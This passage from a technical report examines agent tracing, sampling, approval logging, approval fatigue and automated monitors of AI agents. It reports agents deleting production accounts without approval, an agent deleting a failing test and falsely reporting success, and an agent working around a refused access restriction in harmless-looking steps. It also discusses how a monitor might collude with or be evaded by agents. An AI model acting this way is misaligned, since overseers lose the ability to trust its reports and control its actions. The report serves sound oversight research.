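| A | Website | Handle the request | None | None |
| B | Harness | Invoke cleanup-2 | A | A |
| C | Harness | Model call | B | B |
| D | Harness | Tool call: delete accounts | B | B |
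| E | Tool server | Handle the tool call | D | None (new trace) |
| F | Accounts service | Delete 214 accounts | E | E (new trace) |
| G | Harness | Tool call: start sub-agent | B | B |
| H | Sub-agent's harness | Invoke the sub-agent | G | G |

A reviewer who opens the engineer's request then finds a successful tool call with no spans beneath it. The accounts service did record the deletion, but its span is in a separate trace that has no record of the engineer or the agent. Neither trace contains an error. The reviewer can try to match the two traces by time and call details, but if five runs used the same tool within a second, it may be impossible to tell which deletion belongs to which run.

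Spans can also be missing because they were never recorded. LangChain, the company behind LangSmith, offers a wrapper that records the sessions of agents running on Anthropic's platform. It captures only top-level events, because the sub-agents' events arrive in a separate stream that the wrapper does not yet support. The reviewer sees a request to a sub-agent and an answer with nothing in between, just as when an identifier is lost. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) makes the same point about dashboards, where an empty chart may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

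Breaks like these seem to be common. Wang and colleagues find that logging designs capture the work of individual agents well but record how agents and other components interact less consistently. Some products deliberately ignore an incoming identifier. For example, an interactive Claude Code session doesn't join the trace of the program that launched it.

Other identifiers can link some of the events that a broken trace separates. Honeycomb requires a conversation identifier on every span of an agent conversation and uses it to group the spans, even when they belong to different traces. Anthropic says that an identifier in Cowork, its agent for office work, links all the events that one user prompt triggered. But these identifiers help only with programs that receive them. If the only identifier the harness sends the tool server is `traceparent`, and the server ignores it, the conversation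 identifier won't connect the server's events to the harness's.

Operators can search for broken traces before they need them for an investigation. They can list tool calls that lack the expected matching span from a tool server, and traces that begin in a service that never starts runs on its own. The deletion above would appear in both lists.

A complete trace may still not identify the user. Anthropic notes that when one application serves many people, the Agent SDK's identity attributes describe the application's credential, not the person the application acted for. The developer has to add that person's identity to each request.

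### Sampling at the start and after the end

A company that doesn't want to store every trace has to choose which ones to keep. In head sampling, the first program decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace, then passes the decision along in the `traceparent` flag. If the later programs follow it, they keep or discard the whole trace together. If the website, harness and tool server each independently kept a random 1% of runs, only one run in a million would have all three parts.

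Head sampling uses few resources because programs need not store or send the traces they discard. But the choice of which traces to keep has to rest on what the first program can observe at the start. Under the conventions, programs should supply a few attributes at that moment for this purpose, including the operation, the provider, the requested model and the server's address. A company could use these to keep every run of a newly released model, but not every run that deletes customer accounts, because nobody knows at the start which runs will do that.

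Rare faults are easy to lose this way. If a company keeps each run with probability *p*, and a fault occurs in *k* runs, the chance of keeping at least one faulty run is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a fault appears in five runs and the sampler chooses each run independently at a rate of 1%, the chance of keeping at least one of the five is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. At a rate of 10%, the chance is about 41%. The company would need to keep about 45% of all its runs to raise the chance to 95%.

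In tail sampling, a program collects all the spans of a run and decides whether to keep the run after it has ended. The program can then keep every run that includes an error, payment or deletion, or that a monitor flagged. But it has to hold every run until it decides, which takes seconds for a web request and may take hours for an agent. A sampler set to decide after 30 seconds could discard a run long before the agent does anything worth recording, so operators need to adjust the waiting time or hold the spans on disk.

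Tail sampling also keeps only the runs that match its rules. The scheduling agent that cancelled a patient's appointment too early produced no errors, so a rule that keeps only failed runs would have discarded that run. Keeping a random share of the remaining runs reduces this risk, but the formula above then applies to every fault the rules miss.

Selective storage can also distort statistics. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain an error, and the company keeps all of those and 1% of the other 9,900. The store then holds 199 runs, and about half of them contain an error, although the true rate is 1%. Analysts can correct for this if each trace includes the sampler's probability of keeping it.

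Recording barely slows an agent, so the main reason to keep only a sample of traces is the cost of storage, especially when the harness resends long prompts at every step. For runs that can change important data, it is safer to keep every trace, at least until someone has had time to review it, and to save space by storing repeated text only once.

### Traces exported by the provider

If an agent runs on a provider's servers, the customer cannot add code to the harness or probes to the machine, so the provider has to supply the records. Anthropic already let developers view a timeline of each hosted session in its web console and download the raw events, but those records stayed in Anthropic's system until someone fetched them.

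On 14 October 2026 Anthropic began a public beta that sends traces to a store of the customer's choice. According to *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026), the export covers Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts; the Messages API, through which other programs call its models; and its software libraries for developers. Customers enter a destination in the console for Managed Agents and the Messages API, while the libraries export traces automatically. Each agent turn, model call and tool use arrives as an OpenTelemetry trace with its duration, token counts and identifiers.

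The traces follow the GenAI conventions, so customers can view them beside records from other providers and from their own services. Anthropic lists more than ten compatible products, including Honeycomb, Langfuse and LangSmith, but any tool that accepts OpenTelemetry's standard format will work. *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces* (Daws, 2026) reports that Anthropic added MLflow, a tool from the data company Databricks, in November.

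Because the copy is in the customer's own store, the customer can search it together with other logs and decide how long to keep it. If a hosted agent reports that it updated an order, an engineer can compare the agent's trace with the order system's record.

Exports differ in how much text they contain. The export for Claude's add-ins for Microsoft programs such as Excel and Word can include prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and references to documents, according to Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector*. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a beta service that returns the turns, messages, model calls and actions of a whole session, along with scores and user feedback. Customers should check what an export contains before relying on it for safety review. The provider's own software produces all of these records, so a fault in that software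 could affect both the agent's work and the trace of it.

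## Recording what users see, approve, refuse and interrupt

In the example of the deleted accounts, nobody had approved the deletion. If the harness had asked the engineer first and the engineer had clicked "Allow", the log would contain an approval, but its value would depend on what the engineer saw. The prompt "Allow cleanup-2 to run delete_accounts?" doesn't mention the production database. The engineer would have a fair chance to stop the mistake if the prompt were "Delete 214 accounts from db-2 (production)?"

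A user interaction trace records what the harness showed a user and what the user typed, approved, refused, edited or interrupted. It should share identifiers with the trace of the agent's actions, so a reviewer can match each decision to the tool call it covered.

### The events to record

| Event | What to store | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The exact text, and any details the user had to click to see | What information the user had | Whether the user read it |
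| Action covered | The tool call's identifier and full arguments | Whether the approved action is the one that ran | Whether the user understood its effects |
| Response | The choice, the person, and the times of the prompt and the answer | Who answered, and how quickly | Why they chose that answer |
| Standing permission | The rule, its author and date, and a pointer from every call it allowed | Which calls ran without a new decision | Whether the user foresaw those calls |
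| Interruption | The step at which the user stopped the agent, and what they typed next | That someone was paying attention at that moment | Whether anyone watched the rest of the run |
| Correction | The plan, file or instruction before and after the user's edit | What the user thought was wrong | Mistakes the user missed |
| Agent's question | The question, the options offered and the answer | Which decisions the agent passed to the user | Whether it asked at the right moments |
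| Complaint | The user's words and the run they concern | Harm the user noticed | Harm nobody noticed |

Developers can easily leave the exact approval prompt out of a log because the tool call seems to contain the same information. Claude Code's `tool_decision` event, for example, stores the tool's name, the call's identifier, the decision and its source. An administrator can add the command. But Anthropic lists no field for the prompt as the user saw it, so a reviewer would have to reconstruct it from the command and the software version.

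An experiment shows how much the approval prompt matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look acceptable, but the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

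Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions:

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original restriction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

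Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two interfaces was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. Still, an approval through the first interface is weaker evidence than one through the last, and a log that stores only "approved" does not distinguish them.

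Most products use something close to the weakest interface. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the typical production prompt is a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

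The action can also change between approval and execution, as happened in research on coding agents that Hossain and colleagues cite. Some changes are legitimate. In Claude Code, for example, a permission decision can rewrite the tool's input. The log should therefore store the arguments twice, once when the user answers and once when the tool runs, so software can compare them.

### Standing permissions and refusals

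A standing permission lets later actions run without another prompt. In Claude Code, a user can approve one action, approve a kind of action for the rest of the session, or choose "don't ask again", which saves a permanent rule. The `tool_decision` event records whether an approval was permanent, and whether the user refused a prompt or dismissed it without answering.

When a later call matches a saved rule in an interactive session, however, the event records `config` as the source of the decision. The same label covers company policy, project settings, the current permission mode and tools that are always safe to run. Anthropic notes that the event doesn't indicate which of these applied. A reviewer who finds a harmful command marked `config` can't tell from that event whether the user allowed it last month, an administrator allowed it for everyone, or the user had turned off prompts.

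Another event can narrow this down. It is logged when the permission mode changes, and it records the old mode, the new mode and often the trigger, such as a keyboard shortcut. To settle the question, the harness would have to give each rule an identifier and attach it to every call the rule allows.

A user who clicks "No" may be rejecting one command or a whole approach. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish "do not read my passwords file" from "do not do anything that needs my password". If the log stores that choice instead of only "rejected", a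 reviewer can check whether the agent's next actions complied without having to guess what the user meant.

### How supervision changes with experience

The largest published study of these events is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company used a tool designed to protect users' privacy to analyse millions of interactions. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. But it could study only individual tool calls on its public API, which other companies' software uses to call its models, because it had no reliable way to link those calls into sessions.

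The study measures independence by turn length, the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements contributed along with better models.

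Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns for users with about 10 sessions to around 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

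That interpretation is plausible, but the figures have other possible explanations. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. By default, Claude Code then asked about every action, so part of the increase in automatic approval may reflect users finding the setting that enables it.

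The trace should keep what the user typed after an interruption, because users interrupt for different reasons. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone. A high interruption rate can therefore indicate attentive users, satisfied users or a poor agent.

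Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the stops Claude initiated, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, 12% to request credentials or access, and 11% to seek approval before an action. These figures don't measure how often it should have asked but didn't.

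On the public API, people seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones. Claude also estimated these figures. Anthropic checked manually and found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. The study covers one company's models and mostly software work, in which people can test the results. Its findings may not apply to an agent that handles medical records, and usage has probably changed since early 2026.

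In some other data, "interruption" means that the agent stops to ask the user, not that the user stops the agent. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes a feature of the coding tool Cursor in which a small model reviews risky actions before they run. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and the agent usually then finds a safer way to proceed. About 7% of chats contain at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked, but this is a share of actions, not chats, so it can't be compared directly with the 7%. A log should record who initiated each stop, or an analyst could easily count the agent's questions as user interventions.

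### Supervision outside the permission prompt

Interviews give some idea of what these counts miss. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and identified four kinds of oversight:

- Control in advance: writing standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions.
- Joint planning: revising the agent's plan and splitting the work into small tasks.
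- Live monitoring: watching the agent work and stopping it if necessary.
- Review afterwards: reading the changes and running tests.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agents' work afterwards, and they rarely monitored agents live. When they did monitor live, they mostly skimmed the agent's reasoning or relied on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They may have watched so little because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' company, so their habits may not be typical.

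In Salerno and colleagues' survey a year later, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. Both results can be true, since a person can stop an agent that seems stuck without watching it closely.

The interviews show why a trace should record more than permission prompts. A developer may spend an hour on the instructions and the plan, let the agent run without prompts, and then read every changed line. A log of approvals alone would make this developer look negligent. To capture the developer's work, the trace also needs to include the versions of the instruction file, the edits to the plan, and which changes the developer opened in the review tool.

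When reviewing the agent's work, the developers often treated its plan as an accurate account of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was right. Both assumptions can be wrong. For example, the agent in Zhang's study deleted a test it had failed to convert and reported success. A record that the user approved the plan therefore does not show that they checked the result.

Corrections can also end up in a different run. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent midway did not work, so the developer stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Unless the harness links the new run to the old one, the trace shows an abandoned task followed by a seemingly unrelated success.

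### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading permission prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

The gap suggests, but doesn't prove, that people read plans more carefully than commands. Nearly all routine commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them. A user may also reject a plan because they prefer another design.

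Many users avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people who use AI agents, 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. A standing permission is therefore poor evidence that the user thought about what it would cover.

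To measure how well people detect danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

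The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which a model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. Of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, where a second check was most needed, the testers stopped six, or about 5%.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers, because each saw only one planted command. Unless the vendor randomized when the command appeared, those who had already answered 50 prompts might have been people who clicked fastest from the start.

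The experiment also does not show how people behave on their own projects. The testers had no customers or files of their own to lose, which could have made them careless. Someone who knows a project well might also notice more easily when a command is unrelated to the task. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and a regular user may have answered thousands of prompts before. It is hard to say which effects are larger.

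Anthropic has some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier projects. The comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm. This evidence supports the experiment, but it doesn't show how often people catch dangerous commands on their own projects.

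Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, and the automatic check has weaknesses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the check works better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the August test.

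People do better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of them outside the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the out-of-task actions and approved 94% of the required ones. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, which may explain much of the difference from the coding testers.

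Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the out-of-scope actions when the agent asked. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that ran in this group. In a log, the permission system would appear to be working as designed, even though these actions were unwanted.

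### What a logged approval proves

An accurate approval record proves that someone using a particular account accepted a particular prompt at a particular time. If the log also contains the prompt and the matching arguments, it proves what information the person was given and that the action they accepted is the one that ran. It doesn't prove that they read the prompt, understood the effects or would accept a similar action later. Unless an independent server holds the approval as a grant, the harness is the only source of this evidence.

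How much an approval says about safety depends on how often people approve harmful actions compared with harmless ones:

*R* = P(approve | harmful) / P(approve | harmless)

Let *R* be the probability that people approve a harmful action divided by the probability that they approve a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an approved action is harmful equal the odds before approval multiplied by *R*. If *R* is 1, approval carries no information about whether the action is harmful. If *R* is 0, people never approve a harmful action.

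| Setting | Harmful or out-of-scope actions approved | Other actions approved | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: testers, and users' overall rate | 86.4% | 97% | 0.89 |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 |
| Yan: a decision on every action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 0.43 |
| Hossain and colleagues: linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 |

The first row combines testers with ordinary users, so it is only a rough estimate. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, about 0.9 in every 1,000 approved commands would still be dangerous with an *R* of 0.89, and about 0.3 with an *R* of 0.28. The tasks differ too much for the table to rank the products, but it shows that approvals from two systems can deserve very different weight.

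This affects how reviewers should assign responsibility after an incident. If someone approved a one-line prompt after answering 60 others, that approval is weak grounds for blaming them and a better reason to change the prompt. It is also a poor basis for automation. Salerno and colleagues argue that a tool should not treat repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same answer in future, because the user may just have been tired or in a hurry. Anthropic found a related mistake in its own automatic check, which sometimes treated approval of one action as consent to a similar but more destructive one.

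### Measuring habitual approval

Asking users whether they pay attention isn't enough, and a trace can supply better evidence. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Three measures from a trace are particularly useful.

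**Response time.** Claude Code already records how long each tool call waited for the user's decision. Adults read roughly four words a second, so someone who approves a 40-word prompt in one second has almost certainly not read all of it. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds even with the shortest description, although people who know the project will often need less time. Long delays are weak evidence of careful reading, because the user may have been away from the screen. The most useful figure is therefore the share of high-risk prompts that users approve faster than they could have read them. The harness should start timing when the prompt appears on the screen and record whether the user opened further details.

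**Approval rate by risk class.** An overall approval rate of 97% is hard to interpret because most requests are harmless. Analysts can learn more by comparing the rates for reading and deleting files, or for test and production databases. When Yan's participants decided on every action, they approved 88% of unrequested calls to an airport to confirm a flight but only 21% of unrequested public posts about the user's travels, so they did distinguish between actions. If a team approves deletions from production as readily as file searches, its members may have stopped reading the requests, or its agents may propose only sensible deletions. Standing permissions also distort the rate by removing requests from the count, so analysts should also report how many calls ran without a prompt.

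**Planted test prompts** are the most direct of the three measures because each has a known right answer. As in Anthropic's experiment, the harness should change only what the user sees, so that approving the prompt runs nothing dangerous. The log has to label the event as a test, or a later investigator may mistake it for an attack. Employers should tell staff that such tests take place, without saying when.

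Small tests give rough estimates. If users approve all 20 planted prompts, the true detection rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05. Testing more often gives a more precise estimate but may make people more alert than usual. A company can partly avoid this by spreading a few tests across many users and weeks, and by recording how many prompts each person had already answered that day.

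## Automated monitors that read traces

The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, and many agent actions never reach a user for approval. There are also too many records for people to read afterwards. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) cites a researcher who thinks agents produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. Companies therefore use monitors, which are programs, often language models, that read runs and flag the suspicious ones.

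### From a run to a flag

An operator first has to decide which runs the monitor will read. Reading every run avoids having to guess where trouble will occur, but a monitor built on a language model may then process as much text as the agents did. To reduce the amount of text the model processes, the operator can apply simple checks to every run and send the model only those with a risky tool call, plus a random sample of the rest.

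Software then assembles the context. In the example of the deleted accounts, the deletion by itself looks like routine maintenance. To detect the problem, the monitor also needs the engineer's request, the company's policy on production, and the information that db-2 is the production database and that the deletion had no approval. If a run is too long for the monitor's model, the software has to shorten or split it, and the request and the deletion may end up in different pieces.

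The test can be a fixed rule or a model's judgement. A rule that flags any unapproved deletion from production would catch the example every time, with almost no computation. It would not catch the scheduling agent that cancelled a patient's appointment too early, because the condition the agent broke was in the patient's own words. A language model can compare those words with the order of the calls. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes it as now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its reasoning text or both. However, a model can misread a run, and a trace may contain text designed to mislead it. A rule that checks only structured fields is much harder to fool this way.

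Next, the monitor assigns a category and a severity. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among what monitoring can detect. The category should describe what the agent did and leave its motive for people to judge, since even people disagree about motives. In one of OpenAI's cases, an agent received the same question about the time hundreds of times and eventually replied with instructions meant to manipulate the sender. OpenAI considered this extreme confusion, while an outside reader thought the agent was seriously trying to make the questions stop.

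Vague categories also make a monitor's errors hard to count. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the monitor looked for suspicious behaviour in general, while the grader counted only one kind of failure. Many of the monitor's apparent false alarms were runs that were suspicious in other ways. The monitor also missed runs in which the model attempted misconduct and then admitted it, but the grader still counted them. A written definition should specify whether the category includes attempts that the model admits.

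The last step is to emit the flag. For the deleted accounts, it might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Run | cleanup-2, started 09:00:02 |
| Category | Action outside the user's request |
| Severity | High: data loss in production |
| Events cited | 1 (request for test accounts), 6 (db-2 is production), 7 (214 accounts deleted, no approval) |
| Explanation | The user asked for test accounts only. The agent deleted accounts from production. |
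| Monitor | Model version, instruction version, time of review |

When a monitor lists the events behind a flag, a reviewer can check those records instead of the whole run. Software can also confirm that each cited event exists and matches the monitor's explanation, which catches some of the monitor's mistakes. Recording the monitor's version helps reviewers interpret a jump in flags, which may come from a change to the monitor rather than to the agents.

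### Checking before, during or after

| Timing | Evidence available | What a correct flag can prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Earlier steps and the proposed call | That action | Delay, and harmless work stopped by mistake |
| During a run | Steps so far, with their results | Later actions in the run | Damage done before the next check |
| After a run | The whole run and the final answer | Further damage, and repeats in other runs | Whatever the agent has already done |

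A monitor can prevent an irreversible mistake only if it checks the action before it runs, as Claude Code's auto mode does. But small error rates add up when a monitor checks every call. Suppose a run has 200 harmless tool calls and the monitor has a 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking each one. If the errors are independent, the chance that it blocks at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If each check takes two seconds, the checks also add nearly seven minutes to the run.

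Checks during the run prevented most of the unsafe operations in the experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues, but not those that happened between checks.

A monitor has the most evidence when it reviews a run after it ends. Some misconduct is visible only across many steps, and a false report of success, like the one about the converted tests in Zhang's study, does not exist until the agent writes its final answer. These differences favour combining quick checks before deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to undo with a slower review of the whole run.

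### OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor it runs on the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some company systems, read the code and documentation of the safeguards around them and, in some cases, try to change those safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) gives the main figures.

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most capable model. It read the full history of each conversation, including user and developer messages, the agent's reasoning text, and its tool calls and their outputs. It looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules, and assigned a category and a severity. People saw only the conversations it marked as suspicious, which OpenAI presents as a way to protect staff privacy.

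The system covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest, under 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups. Over tens of millions of runs, that could still leave tens of thousands unmonitored. These runs are not a random sample, and an engineer with an unusual setup may also be giving the agent unusual work.

According to Tarre, the monitor completed its review within 30 minutes of a conversation ending. OpenAI's own summary gives the same figure for a later step, sending more severe cases to human reviewers. Either way, the check came after the agent had acted. OpenAI hoped to shorten the delay and eventually check actions before they run.

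Over five months and tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or roughly seven a day. Many came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test the defences. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent secretly pursues a goal of its own.

In most of the real cases, the agent was too eager to finish a task. One agent was refused access to something it needed and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to a method that complied. It split some of these attempts into steps that each looked harmless. OpenAI found that the developer's instructions had encouraged this behaviour and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

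OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with the interactions that employees reported through internal channels. The monitor had flagged all of these, and others that nobody had reported. In a separate test, in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, the monitor made no errors, though OpenAI notes that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

One of the two main objections from outside readers was that OpenAI was using its latest model to judge agents built on the same model, which might not report itself if it began to scheme. The OpenAI researcher who presented the system accepted that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but thought that the strongest models were still the best monitors on balance. The researcher added that several monitors, including older models, read every run, and that the usual fault was an obsession with completing the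 task or seeming to complete it. A monitor with this fault might still search thoroughly for misconduct, since that is its task, but it might also give confident verdicts without checking the evidence, so the argument is only partly reassuring. Older models help to the extent that their faults differ from those of the newest one.

The other objection was that staff reports are a weak test. Employees report what they notice, and a monitor that reads every message should find conspicuous cases easily, so the comparison gives little information about agents that try to avoid detection. The researcher replied that an agent would first have to work out how to evade the monitor, and the monitor would probably see it doing so, because the models of the time reasoned openly and had little control over what they wrote. Red-teaming the monitor was still a high priority. The reply was reasonable in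 March 2026, but later models have weakened its premise.

### How many flags are correct

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if bad runs are rare. Let π be the share of runs that are bad, *d* the share of bad runs that the monitor flags (its detection rate), and *f* the share of harmless runs that it flags (its false-alarm rate). Out of *N* runs, the monitor correctly flags π*dN* and wrongly flags (1 − π)*fN*. Dividing the correct flags by all flags removes *N*:

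Share of flags that are correct = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Suppose a company has a million runs a day, of which 10 are bad. Its monitor detects 90% of bad runs and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%:

| | Bad runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. Catching all 10 bad runs would raise that share only to 1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to about 8%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

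These rates are plausible, since Anthropic's monitors flag a similar share of transcripts. People read very few of those flagged transcripts. If reviewers in the example picked 50 of the day's 1,009 flags at random, they would have only a 37% chance of seeing at least one of the nine real cases. Reviewers therefore depend heavily on the severity score to move real cases to the top of the queue.

Another remedy is to have a second monitor examine only the flagged runs. If it also detects 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones it receives, about 18 flagged runs remain, eight of them bad. Together, the two monitors catch 81% of the bad runs instead of 90%. This calculation assumes that their errors are independent. Two versions of one model may well flag the same harmless run, which would make the improvement smaller.

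OpenAI counted about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of runs, which is at most one in 10,000, so the false-alarm rate at that severity could not have been much higher than 0.01%. The count does not put a similar limit on the detection rate, because a monitor that missed nearly everything would also raise few alerts.

A monitor can score well in laboratory tests even if most of its flags would be false in real traffic, where bad runs are rare. OpenAI's system card summarises monitors with a measure called g-mean², which is the detection rate multiplied by the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag. The monitor in the example would score 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.90 out of 1, although more than 99% of its flags are wrong. Operators need to estimate how common bad runs are in their own traffic before they can use such a score to predict the workload.

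### Estimating what a monitor missed

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many bad runs its monitor missed in real traffic. Human reviewers could estimate that number by reading a random sample of unflagged runs.

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged runs and find no bad ones. If a share *p* of all unflagged runs were bad, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.1%, the upper limit on the share of bad runs at the 95% confidence level. For any sample of *n* runs with no bad ones, this limit is approximately 3/*n*.

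A limit of 0.1% allows for almost 1,000 missed runs among the 998,991 that the monitor did not flag. In the example, it actually missed one. The monitor caught nine real cases and could have missed up to about 1,000, so the sample is consistent with any detection rate from about 1% to 100%. To show that the monitor missed no more than 10 runs a day, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged runs.

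Random sampling can therefore rule out common failures but not rare ones. It works better on a smaller group of runs where a missed failure would matter most. If 20,000 of the day's runs could change production data, finding no failures in a random sample of 3,000 of them would limit the missed failures in that group to about 20. Reviewers also overlook some failures, and if they recognise only half of the bad runs they read, every limit doubles.

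The same reasoning applies to the absence of alerts at OpenAI's highest severity. If the company monitored 20 million runs and the monitor would catch 90% of scheming runs, then no alerts implies, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one run in six million involved scheming. If the monitor would catch only 1% of them, the limit is about one in 67,000.

Staff can measure detection more directly with planted cases. They have an agent misbehave in a controlled setting, or insert a known bad run into the stream, and count how many cases the monitor flags. If it catches 30 out of 30, its detection rate for such cases is probably above 90%. But the result applies only to the kinds of misconduct staff planted, and an agent may behave differently in a test.

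### The dependence on reasoning text

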